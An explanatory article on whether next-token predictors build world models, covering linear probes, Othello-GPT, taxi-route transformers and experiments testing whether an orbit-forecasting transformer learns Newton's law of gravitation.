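# Physics as a test of whether language models build world models

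## What is the dispute, and what does physics offer that language does not?

A language model is a neural network trained on one task, predicting what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on such networks. Researchers have argued for years about what this training produces inside the network. Some hold that a network that predicts text well enough must contain a world model, an internal representation of the state of whatever the text describes, which it uses to make its predictions. Others hold that the network contains only a very large number of word associations and shortcuts, and that readers supply any understanding its output seems to show.

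Whether a language model builds a world model is hard to test with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a newspaper column and check the network against it. Physics is an attractive testing ground because researchers can specify the state of a simulated planet orbiting a star to as many decimal places as they like, and can simulate as many planets as the experiment needs.

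### Tokens, activations and probes

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, usually pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models pass these vectors through a transformer, a stack of layers in which the vector at each position takes in information from the positions before it. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given "The Moon orbits the", a well-trained network puts most of the probability on "Earth". During training, the software compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the network's weights (numbers, of which a large model has billions or more) to make that token slightly more probable. This step repeats across an enormous body of text.

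Predicting the next word is an old technique. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that older n-gram models predicted each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. The dispute exists largely because transformers take in far longer stretches of text and their output can seem coherent over whole paragraphs.

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes between input and output, differ with every input. Researchers who suspect that a network represents the position of a planet, or the whereabouts of a character in a story, look for that representation in the activations. Engineers can also resume training on a new, usually small dataset, for example to make a model better at following instructions. This is called fine-tuning, and researchers also use it to test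 how readily a network learns a new task.

The tokens don't have to be words. A researcher can round a planet's coordinates into bins, give each bin its own token, and train a transformer to predict the planet's next position by the same method used to predict the next word.

To look for a quantity in the activations, researchers fit a probe. Suppose the quantity is a planet's distance from its star, y. For each of many inputs the researcher records the activation vector h and the true distance, then finds the weights w and the constant b that make ŷ = w·h + b come as close to y as possible. Because the function only multiplies and adds, this is a linear probe. The researcher then tries it on inputs that played no part in the fitting and computes

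R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average distance. An R² of 1 means perfect readings. An R² of 0.9 means that the squared errors add up to a tenth of what they would be if one guessed the average every time, and an R² of 0 means that the probe does no better than that guess.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might itself compute the quantity from activations that merely store the input in compressed form (Mitchell, 2025, *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*). Even when a linear probe works well, the network may not use the quantity that the probe reads. Researchers test this with interventions, in which they change the activations so that the probe would read a different value, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

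### The two positions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the case for world models in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality", he said, meaning the reality that led to the token. He thinks that predicting text requires compressing its statistics, and that compressing them requires understanding what in the world produces them. Astronomy offers an example of such compression. A table of the position of Mars on every night of a century has about 36,500 entries, but about a dozen numbers describing the orbits of Mars and the Earth are enough to regenerate it to good accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) places Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah, two other prominent AI researchers, on the same side.

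Whether predicting text well requires a model of the world depends largely on what "well" means. Actual networks predict imperfectly, from finite data, and there may be ways to match their performance without such a model, even if perfect prediction of all possible text would require one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the extreme case of a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and argues that it would be unhelpful to call the table a model of the game.

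Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that language models never had access to meaning, because a language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only forms. They call such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine. They attribute the coherence people find in the output to the readers, who build a picture of whoever wrote a text and what the writer intended, even when there was no writer.

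Much of this is an argument of principle that no test score could refute, since it would apply even to a network that answered every question correctly. But the same paper also denies that generated text is grounded in "any model of the world", and researchers can at least partly test that claim by examining the inside of the network.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of neural networks for vision, objects on different grounds. Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language* (2022), argued that training on words alone will never bring a machine to a human level of understanding. In April 2026 he had not softened. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) has him calling language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". What they lack, he says, is a system that takes the current state of the world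 and an imagined action and predicts the state that would result. LeCun has no quarrel with world models as such. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that has raised over $1 billion to build them from images, video and other data besides text. (Sutskever, one should add, was speaking as chief scientist of a company that sold language models.)

The worry about shortcuts has the most experimental support. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant and did well on pictures like those in its training set. But it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in the training photographs. *The debate over understanding in AI’s large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a similar case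 in language. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of picking which of two statements fits a short argument. Other researchers then noticed that the presence of words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they rewrote the dataset to remove this clue, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

These networks are small and old by today's standards, and Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, acknowledges that later language models are much less brittle. She suspects they may still rely on large collections of local rules. In early 2025 she concluded that there was still no strong evidence that language models have abstract world models, which is a weaker claim than LeCun's.

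In a 2022 survey of natural-language processing researchers, 51 percent of 480 respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49 percent disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer, who report the survey, suggest a third possibility, that statistical correlations on a large enough scale might do everything human understanding does. It would then be unclear why the correlations should still be called shortcuts.

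More of the usual tests will not settle the dispute. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that any test written in language may contain correlations that let networks of this size achieve near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. A correct answer is therefore compatible with both positions. Deciding between them requires comparing the network with a ground truth beyond the answers, that is, with independent knowledge of what the network would be representing if it represented anything.

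### What a planet provides

Take one planet and its star. The state of this system consists of the planet's position relative to the star, its velocity, and the two masses. Given these, nothing else about the past makes any difference to what happens next. The law that moves the system is Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the pull between the two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. From here a simulator needs only arithmetic. It divides the force by the planet's mass to get the acceleration, uses the acceleration to update the velocity over a short interval, uses the velocity to update the position, and begins again. For the Earth the acceleration comes to about 0.006 metres per second squared, towards the Sun. Over a day this turns the Earth's direction of travel by about one degree, and 365 such days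 bring it back to where it started. The planet's own mass cancels in the division, so a heavy planet and a light one that set out in the same way follow practically the same path.

A researcher who has built such a simulator has three kinds of ground truth. The first is the state. The simulator records the true position, velocity and masses at every step, so the researcher can score a probe's readings against them. The second is the law. If a network can give the force at various points, the researcher can check whether it falls off with the square of the distance, as it should. The third is the answers to questions about altered cases, such as Mitchell's example of what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun's mass increased by 5 percent. To find out, the researcher changes one number and runs the simulator again. If the orbit was a circle beforehand, the Earth would come about 9 percent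 closer to the Sun at its nearest, and the year would shrink to about 332 days.

The distinction matters because a network might have the state and lack the law. Mitchell describes a scale of models from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which also uses examples from the solar system. A map of the planets shows which one is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will stand relative to one another tomorrow. But its gears only reproduce the motion, so it cannot show how the planets would move if the Sun were heavier. That requires a simulator that includes the forces.

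Facts about a city allow a more limited test than physics does. Paris lies at 48.9 degrees north and 2.4 degrees east, and a researcher can test whether a language model's activations contain these numbers when the word "Paris" comes up. The coordinates provide useful ground truth about a state, but no law describes how Paris would move from one latitude to another, and nobody can say where the city would be if the Seine had taken a more northerly course. A probe that recovers the coordinates has found something like a map, and the facts about Paris provide no way to test for more.

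Most text does not provide even this much. A letter of complaint comes from a real situation, with a customer, a late delivery and some anger, but nobody has a complete list of the quantities that make up that situation, let alone their true values or the rule by which they change. Researchers can ask people to label parts of a situation, such as where the characters in a story are, but those labels are themselves human interpretations of the text.

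Board games also offer all three, since the position, the rules and the consequences of a different move are known exactly, and researchers have often used Othello for this reason. Physics has the further advantages that its law fits on one line and that a great deal of ordinary text is about objects that fall, collide and roll away. However, a transformer trained on orbits is not a language model. It has the same design and training task, but it was trained only on coordinates, so applying a finding about it to language models requires further argument.

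### Why Kepler and Newton

Discussions of these experiments keep returning to two names. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He also found that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of a, which is half the long axis of its ellipse:

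T² = k a³,

with the same k for every planet of the Sun. With these rules one can forecast orbits very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived them from his laws of motion and gravitation, and the derivation shows what k is. For a planet much lighter than the Sun, k = 4π² / (G M), where M is the Sun's mass.

The constant k in Kepler's third law depends on the Sun's mass, which Kepler's rules don't include. Kepler's rules and Newton's law give nearly the same prediction of where Mars will be next month. But if the Sun were heavier, one could calculate the new k from Newton's law, while someone who had only Kepler's rules would have to observe the new orbits and fit k again. Kepler's rules also don't give the force on a planet, or anything about a falling stone.

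This makes the pair so useful as a standard of comparison: accuracy in forecasting orbits cannot tell the two accounts apart, and other questions can. Mitchell and Krakauer had already taken the path from Ptolemy's epicycles (circles riding on circles) through Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity as a picture of how human understanding develops, towards models that are more compressed and more causal. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned the picture into an experiment, in which a transformer forecast simulated orbits well but, after fine-tuning to predict forces, did not produce Newton's. They see the same step in biology, where breeders could anticipate the traits of offspring long before Mendel had a theory of genetics. People make this transition from good predictions to world models "all the time", Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models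 figure out the real world?*

In this literature, "Kepler" is shorthand for a predictor that captures only the shape and timing of orbits. The historical Kepler also looked for a physical cause of the planets' motion and proposed a force from the Sun that swept them along. The predictor can use a different k for each star, estimated from the early part of each planet's path. A transformer could therefore, in principle, forecast the motion of planets around stars absent from its training data by fitting a new ellipse each time, with nothing in its activations that corresponds to a mass or a force.

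## What would count as having learned a world model?

Two people could agree on every fact about a transformer that forecasts orbits by fitting ellipses and still disagree about whether it has a world model. Andreas (2025), in *Language Models as World Models?*, grants that some questions in the debate are terminological, but he thinks the most important ones are empirical. Researchers have used different criteria for having a world model, and two well-studied networks, one trained on a board game and one on taxi routes, each meet some of them but not others.

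### A simplified world inside the network

The definition Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 concerns a network's activations. If the network predicts a planet's motion around its star, the world, W, is the planet and star. An observation function, α, turns the world into data, for example by recording the planet's coordinates on fifty successive days. These data are the network's input, X, and the probabilities it assigns to the next coordinates are its output, Y. An inner layer divides the network into two parts. The first, f₁, computes that layer's activations, Z, from the input, and the second, f₂, computes the output from Z.

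Next the researcher picks a simplified world, M, which might consist of the planet's distance from the star and its speed. There are two ways of getting from the world to M. One can take the true state from the simulator and calculate the distance and speed directly, a function that Li and colleagues call φ₁. Or one can observe the world, run the first half of the network, and apply a probe g to the activations. The layer contains the world model M if both ways give the same values, whatever state w the world is in:

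φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because one could apply any function to the activations and call the output M. "Simple" usually means linear for g, but it is harder to define for φ₁ because some worlds, such as the one behind a product review, have no equations. In that case, Li and colleagues use functions that a person can describe or carry out, such as judging whether the reviewer was pleased.

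Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. Li and colleagues treat a rough match as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, and they think many networks may combine such a model with rules of thumb. They also don't require M to represent the future. It can be a snapshot, so the ellipse-fitting transformer would qualify.

### Conditions against trivial world models

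Even a linear probe is powerful when a layer has hundreds of dimensions, and it can easily find something that the network did nothing to produce. Li and colleagues therefore add conditions beyond a successful probe.

A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as the probe could read M directly from the input. The planet's velocity is close to (x_t − x_{t−1})/Δt, the difference between its last two positions divided by the time between them. This is a linear function of the positions, so a linear probe that recovers velocity from the activations may have recovered only what was already in the input. The star's mass is a better target because no linear function of the coordinates yields it. By Newton's law, the mass equals ar²/G, where a is the planet's acceleration and r is its distance from the star. If a linear probe recovered the mass across many different stars, the network must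 have done some nonlinear computation.

A theorem that Floris Takens published in 1980 makes this condition harder to meet than it looks. Suppose n numbers describe the state of a system, the state changes by a fixed smooth rule, and an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 successive readings already contains a faithful copy of the entire state, in the sense that one can pass smoothly from the window to the state and back. A planet moving in a plane around a given star has two coordinates of position and two of velocity, so n is 4, and nine readings of a single quantity, such as the planet's bearing from the star, would normally do. (The conditions do matter. Readings of the distance alone would never reveal which way the ellipse points.)

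Suppose we train a network on such readings and find the full state in its activations. The network may only have copied the state from the window of readings, which already contained it. But Takens's theorem allows the copy in the window to be curved, so that no linear function can read it. If a linear probe then succeeds on the network's activations, the network has at least straightened the copy. Running the same probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, can help test whether training achieved this. The same doubt applies to the maps of cities that researchers have found in language models, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map.

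A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute M from the output either. If a network predicts a planet's next position, its representation of the current position is not emergent. The planet hardly moves in one step, so the network will almost inevitably represent where it is now. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to classify the sentiment of a text, which would be expected to represent sentiment in its middle layers. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

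A *causal* world model also affects the network's output. The activations could contain M in one set of dimensions while the second half of the network used only the others, and M would then have no effect. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they fixed that neuron at zero during generation, the network produced negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it produced positive text. The neuron influences one aspect of the output without determining the next character, and Li and colleagues count this as causal. They reserve the term "causally complete" for a world model that determines the whole output, and they doubt anyone will find one in ChatGPT.

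Finally, a world model may be *local*, meaning that it operates only for some inputs. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) describes an experiment on short texts about pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A linear probe recovered the full state of about 75 percent of the beakers from a language model's activations, compared with 63 percent for guessing that no beaker ever changed. Other researchers then showed that one could get most of the probe's accuracy by noting only whether the text had mentioned emptying a beaker, so this local world model may be rather limited. Li and colleagues suspect, though, that local world models are the most one can hope for from general-purpose language models.

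### Judging a network by what it accepts

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, look at which continuations a network accepts rather than at its activations. They assume that the world has a finite number of states, such as the positions in a board game, and fixed rules for moving between them. Computer scientists call this a deterministic finite automaton. Each sequence of tokens leads to one state, and from each state some continuations are valid and others aren't. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a small threshold, which was 1 percent in the main experiments.

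A network has learned a world model if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that are valid from the state the sequence leads to. It must therefore accept the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state, which Vafa and colleagues call compression. If two sequences lead to different states, the continuations it accepts after them must differ in the same way the valid ones do, which they call distinction.

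"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a network has recovered the world if and only if its set of possible next tokens is right every time. But the share of its next tokens that are valid can be a terrible measure of how close it has come. Suppose Connect-4 is played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and the players drop discs until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is valid unless its column is full. A model that ignores the game and picks a column at random will still score almost perfectly, because no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3 percent, of the states, and in those states every move is valid.

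The remedy is to test longer continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from formal language theory, any two states that really differ have some continuation that is valid from one and invalid from the other. In the Connect-4 example, finding it requires dropping discs into the same column until it overflows on one board but not the other, which can take hundreds of moves.

Vafa and colleagues score compression by taking two sequences that reach the same state, sampling 30 continuations from the network after one of them, and checking whether the network would also accept those continuations after the other. The pair fails if the network rejects even one token. For distinction, they compute recall, the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network treats as distinguishing, and precision, the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

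This procedure does not depend on how the network arrives at its answers, so the lookup table for tic-tac-toe that Li and colleagues refuse to call a model would get a perfect score.

### Grades of model

Andreas prefers a scale to a yes-or-no test. In the same lecture, he places the map, the orrery and the full simulation in that order based on the range of questions each can be used to answer and how much work the user has to do outside it.

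Andreas places language models somewhere between the map and the orrery during ordinary text generation, and higher when they can write out intermediate steps or use tools. He said this in August 2024, before long written reasoning became routine in the leading models. He ranks them this low partly because editing one fact in a model can leave related facts unchanged. Researchers can change a model's activations so that it names Sundar Pichai as head of Apple, but its information about Google does not change to match. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out of a map, pasting it elsewhere, and expecting the rest to stay consistent.

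Even a printed list of city coordinates has a model of the lowest grade on this scale. At the other end, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reserve the term "world model" for causal abstractions that let an agent understand the "underlying governing dynamics" as well as predict future states. By that definition, neither an orrery nor the ellipse-fitting transformer would have one.

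### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour, so a disc can change colour many times. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of the squares played, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. The move the network rated most probable was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17 percent of the time for the version trained on championship games, against 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02 percent when they removed all games starting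 with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

Under the internal definition, M is the board, with each square black, white or empty. Linear probes on the network trained on random games got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong at every layer, hardly better than the roughly 27 percent on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7 percent wrong on the trained network, but about 26 percent wrong on the one with random weights. This difference is evidence that M was learned, as the definition requires. M also counts as emergent, because you can't tell from a list of the legal moves who owns every square.

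Li, Hopkins and colleagues then intervened on the network. They adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 for the unedited network. In another 1,000 cases, they altered the board into a position that no sequence of legal moves can reach, and the average was 0.06. These impossible boards are the best evidence in the paper, because no game in the training data could have contained them.

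Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to read the colour of each disc. The network represents each square as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty, and a linear probe reads these categories well. A disc that belongs to the player about to move is black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which no linear function can do. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, later got near-perfect edits by moving the activations along the directions that linear probes had found. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions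 of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, tentatively concludes that the network uses a great many local rules, whereas a person would work out who owns each square by updating the board after each move. For example, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron roughly shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This rule does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The neuron sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the mistake. Further up, other neurons each respond to arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. In three of the later layers, such neurons recognised about 75 percent of the 1,036 relevant arrangements almost without error. The report could not exclude a single compact algorithm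 running alongside the local rules.

This finding doesn't refute the Othello result, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The internal definition requires only that the network represent the board and that later computation use that representation, regardless of how the network fills in the board. The neurons for legal arrangements are evidence of such use. The finding does count against a world model in the strict sense of Liu and colleagues, because the rule for flipping discs can be stated in one sentence and nobody has found anything so general in the network.

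The transformer's design may explain this untidiness. A reader of the report pointed out that a transformer cannot update the board from move to move as a person does. At each layer it can use only what earlier layers computed for the previous moves, so by the time it has finished computing a board, it is too late to use that board to work out the next one. Another reader thought it plausible that a large collection of local rules is close to the best such a network can do. If so, we can infer little from the untidiness about what a different kind of network could learn from the data.

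### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built their main test from records of taxi rides in New York. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-directional streets, and wrote each ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They used these to generate three training sets: shortest routes, shortest routes under simulated traffic, and random wandering. They trained a separate transformer on each.

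The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 percent of their most probable next turns were legal. Between 96 and 99 percent of the complete routes they produced for new pairs of intersections were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97 percent of the time. A linear probe identified the current intersection at least 91 percent of the time.

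To see what street map these directions implied, Vafa and colleagues had each network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew the streets that the routes required. The procedure favoured the network by using real streets wherever possible and adding a false one only when a route made no sense otherwise. Even so, the maps contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

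The procedure adds a false street for many invalid routes, so any network that makes mistakes will get a somewhat strange map. Vafa and colleagues checked for this by corrupting routes from the true map at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not random slips from an otherwise correct map.

They then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn and let it continue. (The 1 percent that Quanta Magazine describes as the share of streets blocked is actually the chance of a detour at each turn.) They also ran the compression, distinction and detour tests on Othello-GPT, where the detours were forced legal moves. The last three columns of the table give the share of routes or games that stayed valid at each detour rate.

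| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

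The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens, so at a detour rate of 1 percent, roughly a third of the trips would have met at least one detour. About the same share of trips failed, so it seems that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to ruin a route.

Unlike the other networks, the one trained on random wandering handled detours almost perfectly until they replaced at least half of its turns. Yet its implied map was also full of impossible streets, and it failed half of the compression tests. An incoherent map evidently doesn't always do much practical harm.

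### Where the verdicts part

The internal and behavioural definitions agree that the Othello network trained on random games has a world model, but they could disagree about the taxi network trained on shortest routes. A linear probe finds the current intersection 91 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent in an untrained network, so the trained network does seem to compute the location. Only the causal condition of the internal definition remains untested, because Vafa and colleagues did not edit the activations. If such edits changed the next turn as they should, the network would have a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, yet it would still fail nine in ten compression tests. Finding the taxi's location with a probe does not show whether the network will treat two routes to that location alike.

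The internal definition is therefore easy to satisfy, but a failure to satisfy it proves little. The researcher has to choose M and the class of probes in advance, and the wrong choice can hide an existing representation. If the Othello researchers had stopped at linear probes for black and white in 2022, they would have reported no sign that the model represented the board.

The behavioural definition has the opposite fault of penalising small errors severely. If each of the 30 sampled continuations has 20 turns, a network has 600 chances to fail. One that errs at random on one turn in a thousand would fail about 45 percent of the compression tests. The problem is worse in Vafa and colleagues' experiment with language models, which used puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which required it to judge five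 possible further statements the same way after two equivalent descriptions. If its errors were independent, a model that judged single statements correctly 84 percent of the time would get the same score. That accuracy is mediocre, but much less alarming than 0.21 sounds. Still, the Othello network scored 0.98 with 30 sampled continuations, so the test's severity can't explain every low score.

Data from people pursuing a goal creates another difficulty. To recover the world in the behavioural sense, a network must accept every legal continuation, however bad. A perfect predictor of championship Othello would give many legal blunders a probability below 1 percent, and would score lower on distinction even if its activations encoded the whole board. This may explain part of the gap between networks trained on purposeful data and those trained on random data. It does not explain the detour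 results. In that test the network only had to continue legally after someone else's odd move, yet the championship network failed in 95 percent of games at the 10 percent detour rate. The gap is a concern for language models because people write with a purpose, so ordinary text resembles championship games much more than random ones.

Neither definition distinguishes a model that has learned to fit Kepler's ellipses from one that has learned Newton's law of gravitation. The ellipse-fitting transformer represents position and velocity and uses them, as the internal definition requires. It also makes the same forecast for any two paths that bring a planet to the same state around the same star, and different forecasts for different states, so it would pass the behavioural tests too, once someone had adapted them from finite automata to continuous motion. Telling the two models apart requires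 giving them a task other than forecasting orbits. Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe in 2025 for this purpose.

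## Does a transformer that predicts orbits learn Newton's law?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to forecast orbits, then fine-tuned it on tasks where knowing Newton's law would help a lot, such as predicting the force on a planet. The transformer forecast orbits almost perfectly but did badly on the new tasks. However, one of those tasks required a quantity that no network could have worked out from the input, so failure on that task doesn't show whether the transformer had learned Newton's law.

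### Ten million solar systems

The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star between half and five times the Sun's mass. The planets orbit at average distances of 0.3 to 42 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Their masses range from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's (about the mass of Jupiter). The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another and the slight movement of the star. Every path is therefore an exact ellipse, and a network would predict this data no better by computing forces than by fitting ellipses.

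For each system, Vafa and colleagues recorded 1,000 positions, split among its bodies. The positions are a week apart in half of the systems and six months apart in the others, and a token at the start gives the interval. To turn positions into tokens, they divided the range from −50 to 50 AU into 7,000 bins for each coordinate. Each bin is about 2.1 million kilometres wide, and the Earth crosses about eight of them in a week. Each position takes two tokens, one for x and one for y, for a total of about 2,000 tokens per system and 20 billion in all.

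The transformer had 109 million weights, a scale Liu and colleagues compare to that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On systems absent from its training data, its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller, though the uncertainty on that figure is large.

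### The inductive bias probe

A learner that has seen a few examples must guess the rest, and many functions fit those examples. The kind of function it tends to choose is its inductive bias, and every learner needs one. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, shows that no learner does better than any other on average across all the functions that might have produced the data. A learner can therefore do better on some kinds of function only by doing worse on others.

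A world model also restricts the possible functions. If Newton's account is right, any prediction about a planet's motion depends on its state. A network that had learned this should treat two histories alike when it extrapolates, provided they end in the same state. The inductive bias probe tests whether it does by studying the network's behaviour on new tasks. The probes in the previous sections looked at activations instead, and the tests on taxi routes examined a network on the task it was trained for. Vafa (2025) explains in an online summary that he now prefers to study behaviour on new tasks because people want to use these networks on new problems.

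The researcher first picks the state to test for, written φ(x) for an input x. Next comes a large number of small made-up datasets, in which the labels are arbitrary except that inputs with the same state always share a label. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the network on each dataset D and records its predictions, m_D(x), for inputs without labels. These predictions have no single right answer, because the labels were arbitrary. What counts is how the predictions for different inputs go together. When states and labels are discrete, there are two scores:

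R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(x) = m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

The function 1(…) is 1 when the two predictions are equal and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures how often the network gives the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures how often it gives different predictions for two inputs in different states.

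In MIT's article, Vafa pictures a frog that moves along a row of lily pads and calls out each move as right, left or stay. To illustrate the scores, suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on pad 1. The table lists four sequences of calls and the predictions a network might make after fine-tuning on two datasets.

| Calls | Frog ends on | Prediction, dataset A | Prediction, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
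| stay | pad 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, left | pad 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | pad 2 | 1 | 0 |
| stay, right | pad 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two pairs of sequences end on the same pad, which makes four comparisons across the two datasets. The predictions match in three of them, so R-IB is 0.75. Four pairs end on different pads, which makes eight comparisons. The predictions match in two, both in dataset B, so D-IB is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Both scores are necessary because a network that always predicted 0 would get 1 for R-IB and 0 for D-IB.

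With random labels, even a perfect learner would score below 1 on the raw D-IB, because two pads get the same label half the time by chance. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that a perfect model gets 1 and an uninformative model gets 0.

For planets the predictions are decimal numbers, which almost never match exactly, so the comparison has to be one of degree. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Every label was a weighted sum, with random weights, of the six numbers in the state: two for the planet's relative position, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. For each pair of inputs they measured how close the fine-tuned networks' predictions were:

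Î(x, x′) = −E[ (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))² ].

They also computed this quantity for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the sequence of positions. If the transformer extrapolates from the state, it should make similar predictions for the same pairs as the oracle, and a plot of the transformer's values against the oracle's should follow the diagonal.

The transformer did not learn Newton's law. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. The result was the same whether the oracle fitted a straight line or a very small neural network to the state.

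### Five laws of gravity

The probe covers arbitrary functions of the state. Vafa and colleagues tested one function that physicists care about, force, in two ways.

They began with the eight planets of our solar system. They fine-tuned the transformer on the true force vector, which gives the force's direction and strength, at 1 percent of the positions, or roughly ten per planet, and had it predict the vectors at the rest. Its predictions were poor. An oracle given the same labels did well simply by finding, for each new point, the two labelled points with the most similar true states and using their forces.

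The other experiment concerned only the strength of the force, in 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each. After fine-tuning, Vafa and colleagues took the transformer's predictions at 1,000 test points and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits given numbers. The search could combine the two masses and the distance by addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They repeated it on five samples of test points, which they call galaxies. From the oracle's predictions, the search recovered Newton's law all five times. From the transformer's predictions, it produced these formulas:

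| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance r. The formula for sample 2 gives a value between 0.54 and 1 whatever the mass, while the true force varies by a factor of more than a billion over the simulated range of masses and distances.

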